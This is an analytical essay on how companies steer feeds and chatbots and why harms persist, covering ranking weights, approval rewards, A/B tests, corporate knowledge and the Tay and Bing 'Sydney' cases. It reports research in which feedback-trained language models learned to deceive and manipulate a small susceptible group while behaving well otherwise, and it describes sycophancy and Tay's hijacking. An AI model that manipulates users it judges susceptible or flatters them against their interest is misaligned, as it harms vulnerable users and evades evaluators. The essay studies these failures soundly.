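# Awareness, Willingness and Intent: Which Fails First When Companies Run Recommender and Chat Systems

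## How companies steer feeds and chatbots, and how outsiders learn what went wrong

Some of the billions of people who use social-media feeds and chatbots are harmed by them. When a harm continues for months or years, the company that runs the system may not have noticed it, may have noticed it but refused to accept the loss that fixing it would bring, or may have been content with it. Which of these failures comes first, and which is the most common? A company needs awareness, willingness and good intent at the same time, because knowing about a harm changes nothing if the company won't accept the loss, and a company that is content with a harm has no reason to look for it or fix it. Much of the evidence concerns weights, rewards and tests, so this section begins with how the systems work.

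### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an early essay on the subject, Vendrov and Nixon gave the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Instagram as central examples. Facebook (2021) put the number of posts to consider at more than 1,000 per user per day, for more than two billion people, which is far too many for human editors. A lightweight model first cuts each user's posts to about 500, a heavier model scores those, and a final pass adds variety so that the user does not get five videos in a row.

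Most of the steering happens in the scoring. For each post, the model estimates the probability that this particular viewer will take each of several actions. X (2026), in the notes to its published code, lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software then multiplies each probability by a number that the developers chose, the weight, and adds up the results:

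score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Facebook's 2021 formula has the same form. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The weights express what the company wants more of.

Suppose two posts compete for the top of one person's feed, a neighbour's photograph of a new garden and a complaint about parking that invites an argument. The example uses X's real ranking weights, but the probabilities below are invented. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, the code Twitter (now X) released in 2023 gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5. The weights X published in August 2026 lowered the figure for a reply to 5.0.

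| | Like | Reply | Repost | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.355 | 0.270 |
| Parking complaint | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.465 | 0.210 |

The complaint's first score, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.03 + 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.465. The complaint ranks above the garden post under the old weight and below it under the new one. The order flips when the reply weight passes 8, even though the posts and the viewer are the same. A developer could set the reply weight at 13.5 just to get more conversation, without having quarrels in mind.

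Some weights are negative. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the August 2026 values as −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report. The report weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. X added a note to the code explaining this after some readers divided 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model gave the parking complaint an unusually high 1-in-2,000 chance of a report, the complaint's score would fall by 0.117, putting it just below the garden photograph even under the old reply weight.

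Facebook considered it an advantage that, in the weighted sum, an action a person rarely takes automatically plays a minimal role. This is also a hazard because reports and blocks, the clearest signs of trouble that a feed collects, are rare and so barely affect the score unless someone deliberately gives them a very large weight.

A score can also include signals other than engagement, which is measured use such as clicks and time spent. Facebook wrote that it surveys people on which posts were worth their time and uses the answers when it combines its predictions. Meta, Facebook's parent company, also says it predicts whether a post is problematic and should reach fewer people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. The participants saw much unused potential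 in non-engagement signals but named the quantity and quality of the data as obstacles. Survey answers are harder to collect than likes because people have to stop scrolling to give them. Vendrov and Nixon had complained that the popular feeds optimise what is easy to measure, though they later added that the evidence directly linking recommender systems to concrete harms was quite weak.

### How approval shapes a chatbot

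A chatbot starts as a language model trained on a lot of text, and the company then adjusts it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training software rates them, and each round of adjustment makes highly rated answers more likely.

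The ratings combine several reward signals, which measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The last of these can come directly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, a signal that OpenAI added in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each signal has a relative weight, as in a feed. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a flawed business plan. A frank answer rates 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one rates 0.6 and 0.9 (these numbers are also invented). If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval 0.5, the frank answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.05. If the weight on approval rises to 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy, which means flattering and agreeing with the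 user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interest.

A bad reward in a chatbot's training is much harder to undo than a bad ranking weight in a feed. The feed applies its weights each time someone opens the app, so an engineer can fix a bad one by editing a number. A reward is applied during training, and its effects spread throughout the model and mix with those of the rest of training, so engineers can't remove them afterwards by editing a single number.

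### What a developer can change

Companies can change a feed most quickly by adjusting its ranking weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* focuses on the weighted sum because it is a design choice that a platform can easily change. Weights can be quite specific. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of X's August code, describes a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. Training rewards are the nearest equivalent for a chatbot, but they work slowly because a new reward takes effect only through new training.

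Engineers can change a chatbot's behavior in an evening by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. The trained model keeps its tendencies, though, so a new prompt usually reduces a problem without removing it.

Filters remove content entirely. X drops duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts before scoring, and checks for spam, violence and gore afterwards. Antipov explains that some of X's filters remove a post only from the recommendations of people who don't follow its author, so followers still see it. A chatbot company can similarly use a separate program to screen messages and replies.

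Age limits shut minors out of a product or give them a different version of it, if the company knows which users are minors. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, report that Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost all US states. They add that Meta had maintained for years that meaningfully safer apps would break its products.

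Companies can also roll a system back to an earlier version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours in one 2025 case. Rollback is the most complete remedy for a harm that a recent change introduced, but it can't fix a harm that has existed since the product launched, because every earlier version has the same problem.

### How an A/B test decides a launch

Before a company releases a change to everyone, it usually runs an A/B test. It gives the new version to a random group of users, keeps a comparable group on the old version, and compares the results. Because users are assigned to the groups at random, the company can conclude that the change caused any difference too large to be explained by chance.

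A/B tests can detect very small changes. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new way of finding candidate videos for TikTok (it is unrelated to X). In A/B tests, two successive launches raised engagement with the kind of content the system served by a total of about 4.1%. General engagement rose by only 0.0111%, but the researchers could still distinguish that from noise. A company that can detect such a small change in use would still miss a much larger change in users' distress if its tests didn't measure distress.

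In 2025, OpenAI listed what it measures in A/B tests of its chatbot: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures show whether people liked the new model or used it more, but not whether its replies did them good. OpenAI also ran automated evaluations and safety checks, and had experienced staff talk to each new model at length. But A/B test results are hard to argue against in a launch meeting because they are numbers from real users.

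Such tests also miss two other kinds of harm. A test lasting a few weeks will not catch an effect that takes a year to build up. And if a change makes people nastier to one another, the comparison group experiences that nastiness too, which shrinks the measured difference.

The decision to launch a change is easy only when the measures all improve or all get worse. If a change cuts reports of bullying by 5% but also cuts daily sessions by 0.2%, a manager has to decide whether to launch it, because statistics can't settle the question. A record of such a decision is about the best evidence on willingness, because it shows the benefit, the loss and the choice in one place.

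### How outsiders find out

Companies do very little of this in public. Outsiders learn about it mostly from five kinds of source, each good for some purposes and poor for others.

A post-mortem, such as OpenAI's, is a company's own account of a failure. The company knows its process better than any outsider, and there is little reason to doubt its embarrassing admissions. Its reassuring claims deserve less trust, because it chooses which facts to include and has its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit, to consider. Post-mortems may well lean towards failures of awareness, since it is more comfortable for a company to say it missed a problem than to admit it noticed and went ahead.

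Leaked documents are valuable because staff wrote them before anyone knew how events would turn out, so they can show that someone had measured a harm by a certain month. They seldom show who read them or why nothing was done. They are also an incomplete record, because the leaker chose which ones to take and there are no studies to leak about harms that nobody examined.

Whistleblowers can supply details the papers lack, such as who was in the meeting and what reasons people gave. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution for lying, which makes their testimony somewhat more credible. But a single employee sees only a small part of a very large company, and may have left it angry.

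In a lawsuit, a court can compel a company to hand over internal messages and test results that it would not volunteer. The public usually first sees these documents in the plaintiffs' filings, as short extracts that lawyers chose to help win the case. In an extract, a sentence from a chat between two engineers can look like company policy. When a court unseals the full document, it is far more useful than the extract.

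Outside audits depend less on anyone's good faith than other ways of learning what went wrong. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) follows a single post through the company's published code and ties every claim to a line in one permanently archived version, so anyone can check it. But published code quickly goes out of date. After the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms often change their weights. The audit examined code from 2025, and X had introduced a new system by the time the audit appeared in November 2026.

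Auditors also see only what the company publishes. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, found the 2023 code release heavily redacted and incomplete but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. X has updated the code since then, though not regularly. The Knight First Amendment Institute recorded an update soon after the release, and the audit used a 2025 version, so Social Media Today overstated the problem when it later wrote that X had never updated the code despite Elon Musk's promise to do so. Graham, an academic at Queensland University of Technology, concludes that governments must make transparency compulsory.

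Even with complete code, outsiders would lack some of the information they need. X states that it has removed most of the hand-made rules from its system and relies on a trained model to learn what is relevant to each user. A reader of the code can see that a reply has a weight of 5, but not which posts the model predicts a lonely sixteen-year-old will reply to. The code also doesn't show what executives knew when they chose that weight.

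Since the same statement can reach the public by several of these routes, it helps to grade each claim by who asserts it. A finding is a decision by a court or regulator, an admission is something the company has conceded, and an allegation is an unsettled claim by a plaintiff, witness or leaker. The grades do not measure probability. A detailed allegation supported by documents may be more likely to be true than an admission that a company worded to end discussion of a subject, and a court can overturn a finding on appeal. Courts and regulators also decide legal questions, such as whether a company misled consumers, which may differ from the question of what it knew and when.

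Internal documents are hard to grade. A company that accepts a leaked memo as genuine has admitted that an employee wrote it. The claim that the company as a whole understood the harm, or chose it, remains an allegation until the company admits it or a court confirms it. Settlements fit none of the grades. Meta's agreement with the attorneys general is good evidence that the company could change its apps for teenagers, but it does not show what Meta knew in the years before.

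## The three conditions, and how to tell which one failed

Management researchers explain why companies fail to respond to a threat in much the same terms. *Competitive tension*, a study of rivalry between firms, starts from the idea that a firm responds to a rival's move if it is aware of the move, motivated to act and capable of acting. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises a similar scheme by Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman, in which leaders must recognise a foreseeable threat, prioritise it and then mobilise against it. Neither scheme includes intent, because nobody suspects a firm of wanting its rival to win. Intent is relevant to social-media and chatbot companies because people suspect them of being content with some harms, since heavy use that hurts a user can earn the company money.

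### What each condition means

Awareness is a company's knowledge of what its system does to users, and it has four levels. For example, a feed might keep some teenagers up at night. The company's servers log sessions at 3 a.m., so the harm is recorded in data. An analyst counts those sessions, so someone has measured it. A researcher connects them with lost sleep, so someone understands it as a harm. At the fourth level, a manager who can change the feed or its notifications hears about it. Knowledge can stop at any level. The analyst might present the 3 a.m. sessions as good news because they raise engagement.

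A company becomes aware of a harm only when someone sees it happening. If an engineer warns before launch that late notifications will keep children up, the company has a prediction but is not yet aware of the harm. The warning does give the company a reason to measure, and it matters a great deal for blame. But someone in a large company has predicted almost everything, so if every warning counted as awareness, large companies would count as aware of almost every harm, including many that never occurred.

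Willingness is readiness to correct a known harm even when doing so reduces usage or revenue. Its limit is the largest loss the company will accept for a given reduction in harm. Outsiders can't observe this limit directly, but they can narrow it down from the company's decisions. If a company gives up 0.2% of sessions to cut bullying reports by 5%, its limit for that reduction is at least 0.2%. If it refuses a fix that would achieve the same reduction but lose 0.5% of sessions, its limit is below 0.5%. Outsiders can't infer anything about willingness when a company accepts a fix that loses no usage or revenue.

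Refusals need careful interpretation too. A manager who thinks the 5% drop is a statistical fluke hasn't really refused to accept a 5% drop. Another manager might reject a chatbot filter because it would also cut off people who are asking for help, which may be a mistake but isn't a refusal to lose revenue.

Ability means having a fix that works. It is separate from the three conditions, since a company can be aware, willing and well-meaning and still lack one. Companies have an obvious incentive to say "we can't" when they mean "we won't". In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) advises against taking officials literally when they say they had no choice. They usually mean that they didn't choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who had to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Meta's old position that meaningfully safer apps would break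 its products could be a claim of this kind. It might mean that no safer version would work, or that a safer version would work but people would use it less.

Intent is what the company is aiming for. At one end, a company sincerely opposes the harm and tries to detect it. An indifferent company gives no thought to the teenagers' sleep. A company that knowingly accepts the harm sees that they are losing sleep and carries on to keep the sessions. At the other end, a company seeks the harm, for instance by sending notifications at 3 a.m. because it has learned that tired teenagers scroll for longer.

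An incentive is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. Every company that earns money from use has some incentive to leave a habit-forming feature alone, so the incentive can't explain why one company removes the feature and another keeps it. A lot of harm can also be explained without bad intent. Vendrov and Nixon asked why companies had not already brought recommender systems into line with users' interests, and considered three structural reasons: it might not be worth much money, it might be very difficult, or the solution might be a public good, which benefits everyone while one firm bears the cost of inventing it. They favoured a mixture of the last two. On that account, companies mainly lack the ability to fix the problem, and they underinvest in acquiring it.

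### Testing for each condition

To find out whether a missing condition kept a harm going, one can imagine that the condition had been met and ask whether the harm would have continued. The same test works for ability.

| What may have been missing | Question | Answer that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Would the harm have continued if the people able to change the system had known about it? | No |
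| Ability | Would it have continued if they had had a fix that worked? | No |
| Willingness | Would it have continued if the fix had cost nothing? | No |
| Intent | Would the company have turned down a free fix, or tried to bring the harm back after it had gone? | Yes |

Asking whether a company would have taken a free fix separates willingness from intent. Any company that refuses to pay for a fix knowingly accepts the harm in some sense, and if that alone counted as bad intent, intent would fail whenever willingness did. A company that would gladly have taken the fix for free objects to the price, whereas intent fails when the company would have ignored even a free fix because it doesn't mind the harm.

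These questions give the wrong answer when two conditions are missing at once. For example, managers may not know about a harm and would refuse to pay for a fix if they did. Telling them would not have ended the harm, and neither would a free fix, since nobody knew there was anything to fix. So neither awareness nor willingness seems to be the problem, though both were missing. Thompson discusses the same puzzle in the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which would clear everyone in turn. Following the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, he counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. We can likewise ask about each condition on the assumption that all the others were in place. If a willing, able and well-meaning company would have ended the harm had it known, then awareness was missing, whatever else was missing too.

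A limitation of this solution is that a "no" shows only that a condition was lacking, not that supplying it would have helped the actual company's users.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, and in a large one the relevant facts may be scattered among people who never meet. American lawyers usually trace this problem to *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that in cash by handing a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until after a grand jury subpoena in 1985.

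The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees together knew from their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict a company merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no one person had all of it. The jury also had to find that the failure was wilful. The judge said it could do so if an employee wilfully failed to file or if the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted two head tellers of helping it break the law.

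The bank's objection still has some force. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) illustrates it with small change. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, you have all the information you need to tell whether you have five dollars, but you don't know until you add it up (you have $4.94). A company is in the same position if its complaint forms, session logs and survey answers would together reveal a harm but nobody has combined them.

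According to Diamantis, most US federal courts instead require one employee to have had all the guilty knowledge. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that managers could defeat this rule by splitting staff into separate units so that no one ever knew enough. Diamantis argues that adding up everyone's knowledge instead pushes companies to collect and process information at great expense, and he quotes a court that feared this approach "would likely paralyze a corporation". Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that courts have used this second rule only occasionally. Diamantis would replace both rules with a sliding scale. The less it would have cost a company to work something out, and the more routinely similar companies do so, the more willing a court should be to say that the company knew it.

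Philosophers face a related difficulty, which Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Philip Pettit described a further "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome although none of its members is. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that both conclusions are premature and rest on a faulty method for assigning responsibility.

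Most of this argument is about blame. Why a harm continued depends less on how much the employees knew in total than on where in the company the knowledge was. Thompson notes in *Designing Responsibility* that people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know, though he adds that they usually should know. If an analyst proves that a ranking weight is hurting people but can't change the weight or persuade anyone who can, the feed stays unchanged. So awareness has a fourth level, and a company is fully aware only when someone with authority over the system knows. For a single ranking weight, that person may be a product manager three or four levels below the chief executive.

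Dating only the fourth level would make this definition too kind to companies, because it would reward a chief executive for staying uninformed. The history should therefore date the other levels too. If analysts measured a harm in February and the responsible manager heard about it in May, it should include both dates, and the three months between them need explaining. Diamantis designed his two considerations for courts, but they also help assess such a delay. A delay is easier to excuse if connecting the evidence would have taken a year of research than if it would have taken one email.

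### When a company chooses not to look

Lack of willingness can lead to lack of awareness, because a company that doesn't want to pay for a fix has a good reason not to find out that it needs one. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* (Van Portfliet and Fanchini, 2023) quotes her description of it as "deliberate insulation from unsettling information", which can help an organisation deny liability after a disaster. New Humanist, introducing an interview with her, gives the example of Rupert Murdoch, who said when Britain's phone-hacking scandal broke in 2011 that he had known nothing of the crimes in his media empire.

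To avoid a fact, a person must already know something about it. Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015) explains McGoey's term for this, "negative knowledge", which is knowledge of the limits of knowing and of the trouble that knowing can cause. A manager who cancels a study of teenagers' sleep because the results could only hurt the company already has a fair idea of what the study would find.

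The law has a similar idea, called wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court defined it in the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, text on FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him the fryer was a copy. He didn't find SEB's patent and gave Pentalpha a reassuring letter.

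The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it both believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Wilful blindness is therefore more serious than recklessness (ignoring a known risk) or negligence (failing to notice what one should have noticed). Pentalpha met the test mainly because it had withheld information from its lawyer. A technology company could do much the same by commissioning a safety review and not asking about the harm it suspects. Lawyers' edits to Meta's research raise the related worry that a finding may not reach the people who need it.

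Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge. The majority's view seems reasonable for assigning guilt, since the doctrine is traditionally justified on the grounds that people who blind themselves are as culpable as people who know. But Kennedy's distinction is more useful for diagnosing what went wrong. The executives who cancelled the sleep study don't know how many teenagers are losing sleep because they were unwilling to find out. A history that recorded only "the company was unaware" would leave out that cause.

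Gaps in a company's knowledge are not always deliberate. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, open with Mark Zuckerberg's refusal before Congress to admit intentional wrongdoing over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and ask whether his claimed ignorance was justified. They treat wilful ignorance as a matter of degree, spread among people who think that asking is not their job or could damage their careers, whereas McGoey pictures an organisation with a single strategy of ignorance. They cite a study by Schaefer in which managers avoided information that might show they had failed or force them into difficult decisions. The philosopher Säde Hormio adds that an organisation's design can create ignorance even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. If one team handles complaints and another runs the ranking model, each can do its job well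 without learning what the other knows.

Experiments on individuals suggest that people commonly avoid inconvenient facts. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when the experimenters provided the information. Executives with a research department are in a different position from people in an experiment, so the 40% is a poor guide to how often companies do this. The 15.6-point gap is more helpful, because it means that some people who would rather not know behave better once somebody tells them. Even when people choose ignorance, the ignorance itself can therefore prolong a harm, so an unwelcome report is worth sending.

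In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman said of leaders who miss warning signs that the truth often lies between not noticing and noticing without acting. He's probably right, so any rule for separating awareness from willingness will misclassify some cases. The two-part test from *Global-Tech* is a sensible rule to use. A failure belongs to willingness if the people in charge suspected a harm and deliberately avoided seeing the evidence, and to awareness if they were merely incurious or badly organised. This favours companies, because deliberate avoidance seldom leaves a written record, but the alternative is to infer a motive from the absence of a study.

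### What "fails first" can mean

"Failing first" can mean that a condition was missing before the others were. Which condition that was can differ from one harm to the next.

"First" can also mean earliest in the chain of control, which runs from data to measurement, to someone with authority, and then to a fix. Awareness comes before willingness in that chain in every company, so no evidence about Facebook or OpenAI could change the order. Intent has no fixed place in the chain, because what a company wants affects both what it looks for and what it will give up to fix a problem.

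People who ask which condition usually fails first often want to know which failure is most common across cases, but that can be measured in several ways. If ten harms each went unnoticed for a week, and the company then refused for a year to fix them, awareness was missing earliest in all ten cases, awareness and willingness both failed in all ten, and the lack of willingness accounts for about 98% of the time. Each of these results could support a different conclusion. It therefore helps to distinguish the first failure, which is the condition that was missing earliest in the history of a harm, from the longest failure, which is the condition whose absence accounts for most of the time the harm continued.

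Suppose a harm begins on 1 January and the executives who could stop it learn of it on 1 May. Their engineers offer them a fix that works but reduces sessions by 1%, and they refuse it. A court compels the company to adopt the fix on 1 May of the following year, and the harm ends after 16 months. Awareness failed first, for the 4 months before the executives knew. Willingness then failed for 12 months, when they knew and had a fix but wouldn't accept the lost sessions. The court's order ended the harm without making the company any more willing, since the company was never prepared to give up as much as 1% of sessions to end it.

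Small additions to this history change the result:

- If the engineers had needed until 1 September to build the fix, the history would show 4 months without awareness, 4 without ability and 8 without willingness.
- If a vice-president who suspected the harm had cancelled a study of it on 1 March to keep the results away from the executives, awareness would account for only 2 months and willingness for 14.
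- If the vice-president had cancelled the study in December, before the harm began, willingness would be both the first failure and the longest, at 16 months.

A single email about that study could therefore reverse the answer to the question of what failed first, and outsiders rarely see such emails.

Ranking failures by date also makes awareness look like the first to fail, partly because of how the record accumulates. Nobody can refuse to fix a harm they haven't heard of, so unwillingness usually leaves no record until somebody tells the people in charge. The executives who refused the fix in May might well have refused it in January, but there is no decision from January to show it. The length of each failure is a useful check, because it shows what the company did after it learned of the harm.

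### The coding rule

To compare companies fairly, a count has to treat every history in the same way. The rule takes one harm in one product at a time:

1. Date the beginning and end of the harm, and the point at which the company reached each of the four levels of awareness. If the harm is still going on, count up to the latest evidence.
2. Count a month against awareness if nobody with authority to change the system knew about the harm. Count it against willingness instead if the evidence shows that people in charge suspected the harm and deliberately blocked the study or report that would have confirmed it.
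3. Once someone with authority knows, count a month against ability if the company was looking for a working fix and didn't have one. Count it against willingness if the company refused a fix because of the loss, left a fix unused or made no effort to find one.
4. Count a month against intent, in place of anything else, only if there is evidence that the company would have turned down a free fix or wanted the harm. A profit motive alone is not enough.
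5. The first failure is whichever of the three conditions, or ability, the earliest month counts against, and the longest failure is the one with the most months. If a date is missing and a plausible range of dates would change either answer, enter "unknown".
6. Mark each answer as resting on a finding, an admission or an allegation. If leaving out the allegations would change the answer, record both versions.

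## Harms that companies had not measured

Ranking failures by date tends to put awareness first, since nobody can know about a harm on its first day. A more serious reason to put it first is that the usual monitoring methods miss certain kinds of harm, so a company can monitor its system in good faith and still not know about them for months or years.

Companies often have no metric for a harm. They count clicks, sessions and ratings from the start, but they can't measure a harm until someone has thought of it. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes harms that can appear when developers add generative models to a recommender system. The researchers, who work at Pinterest, point out that these harms can occur without anyone intending them and that some result from attempts to prevent other harms. They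 think developers are least likely to anticipate the harms that come from combining components.

### How an average hides 500 people

Suppose a company tests a new version of its chatbot on a million users and leaves half of them on the old version. A survey measures satisfaction from 0 to 100, and users of the old version average 70. The new version makes almost everyone who gets it slightly happier, but it does serious damage to 0.1% of them, or 500 people. (All of these numbers are invented.)

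| Users of the new version | Number | Change in satisfaction | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly happier | 499,500 | +0.5 | +0.4995 |
| Badly harmed | 500 | −40 | −0.04 |
| Everyone | 500,000 | | +0.4595 |

The average rises by 0.46 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 between two groups of this size (20 × √(2/500,000)). The rise is more than eleven times that, so the team is right to be practically certain that users like the new version better on average. The manager approves the launch, and once 100 million people have the new version, it is harming about 100,000 of them.

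More severe harm would hardly change the result. If all 500 people fell from 70 to zero, the lowest possible score, the average would still rise by 0.43 points. People who are doing badly may also stop answering surveys. If all 500 stopped, the average among everyone else would rise by half a point, and the test would look slightly better than if they had answered.

The same test could easily have caught the harm. Suppose 0.2% of users normally send the chatbot a message that mentions despair, and the 500 harmed people now send one too. That makes about 1,000 people in the old group and 1,500 in the new one, when chance would typically produce a gap of about 50. The company had enough data and only needed to think of counting those messages. But counting everything wouldn't have solved the problem, because a team that checks 1,000 measures at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 50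 false alarms from a change that does nothing. This gives managers a legitimate reason to rely on a few averages.

### Training on users' approval

Training a chatbot on users' approval can systematically harm a small fraction of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, who asked for things like emotional support or help with a booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when that raised the ratings. In one experiment, where only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

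An evaluator who sampled that model's conversations at random would mostly have seen good behaviour. Further safety training and using a second model to filter out bad answers both helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes produced subtler manipulation. Language models played the users in these experiments, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

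*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The study measured potential rather than actual harm, and a high rating doesn't prove that anyone was misled. Still, the results make both assumptions of the invented example look realistic, that serious cases are rare and that users may approve of conversations that harm them. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it added thumbs-up ratings to ChatGPT's rewards.

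Privacy is one reason companies don't find such cases sooner. Most users would object to engineers reading their chats, so Sharma and colleagues had software classify the conversations. A company may also not know who belongs to a vulnerable group. Herlihy and colleagues distinguish all of a user's sensitive attributes from those a recommender can observe. If someone searches for "books for teenagers", the company learns the reader's likely age but not their gender. A company that keeps no record of its users' health, as most people would want, can't easily check whether its feed is worse for people with eating disorders.

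### Microsoft's two chatbots

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. It was also encouraged by XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. A group of users then exploited a weakness in Tay through a coordinated attack, and the bot posted racist tweets and, as BBC's *Tay* reported, denied the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down less than a day after launch and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

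Tay was almost purely a failure of awareness. Microsoft had looked for abuse before the launch but missed this kind. It found out within hours because many strangers were reading Tay's public tweets. The quick shutdown is weak evidence of willingness, since Tay was an experiment and Microsoft gave up almost nothing by ending it.

Discovery took much longer with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, because people talked to it in private. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of public testing, reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were a thumbs-up. It added that users could provoke replies that were unhelpful or not in the intended tone in chats of 15 or more questions. Microsoft assured readers that most wouldn't run into this. Meanwhile, the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose published his disturbing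 conversation with the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it.

Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per chat and 50 turns a day. It explained that most users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. This was the averaging problem in a real product, since most chats were short and the trouble was concentrated in the long ones. Microsoft had not expected people to use the chatbot for "social entertainment", so it had less reason to test two-hour conversations.

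Microsoft did have some warning. Fortune (2023) found a post on the company's support forum from 23 November 2022, in which a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained of replies such as "you are irrelevant and doomed". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that a customer service representative asked whether one complaint was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, tweeted after the launch that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

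The problem was on record for about twelve weeks before Microsoft limited the chats. Parakhin apparently didn't know about it, but someone below him may have. The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. If that is right, engineers understood the problem while the person responsible for the product was telling the public that it didn't exist. Under the coding rule, those weeks still count as a failure of awareness unless one of the engineers had the authority to delay the launch.

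More recent reports suggest that Microsoft may have skipped a chance to find out. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review models before release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which reported that Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that a former OpenAI employee named Campbell gave similar testimony in Musk's case against the company, though she added that the model did not present a huge risk. Microsoft has stated that the board's review process did cover GPT-4, and the two accounts could both be true if the review came after the Indian test. Nothing here shows that Microsoft skipped the review to avoid bad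 news, and this looks more like haste than wilful blindness. It also isn't clear that Gupta was talking to GPT-4.

### Effects that engineers could measure but not explain

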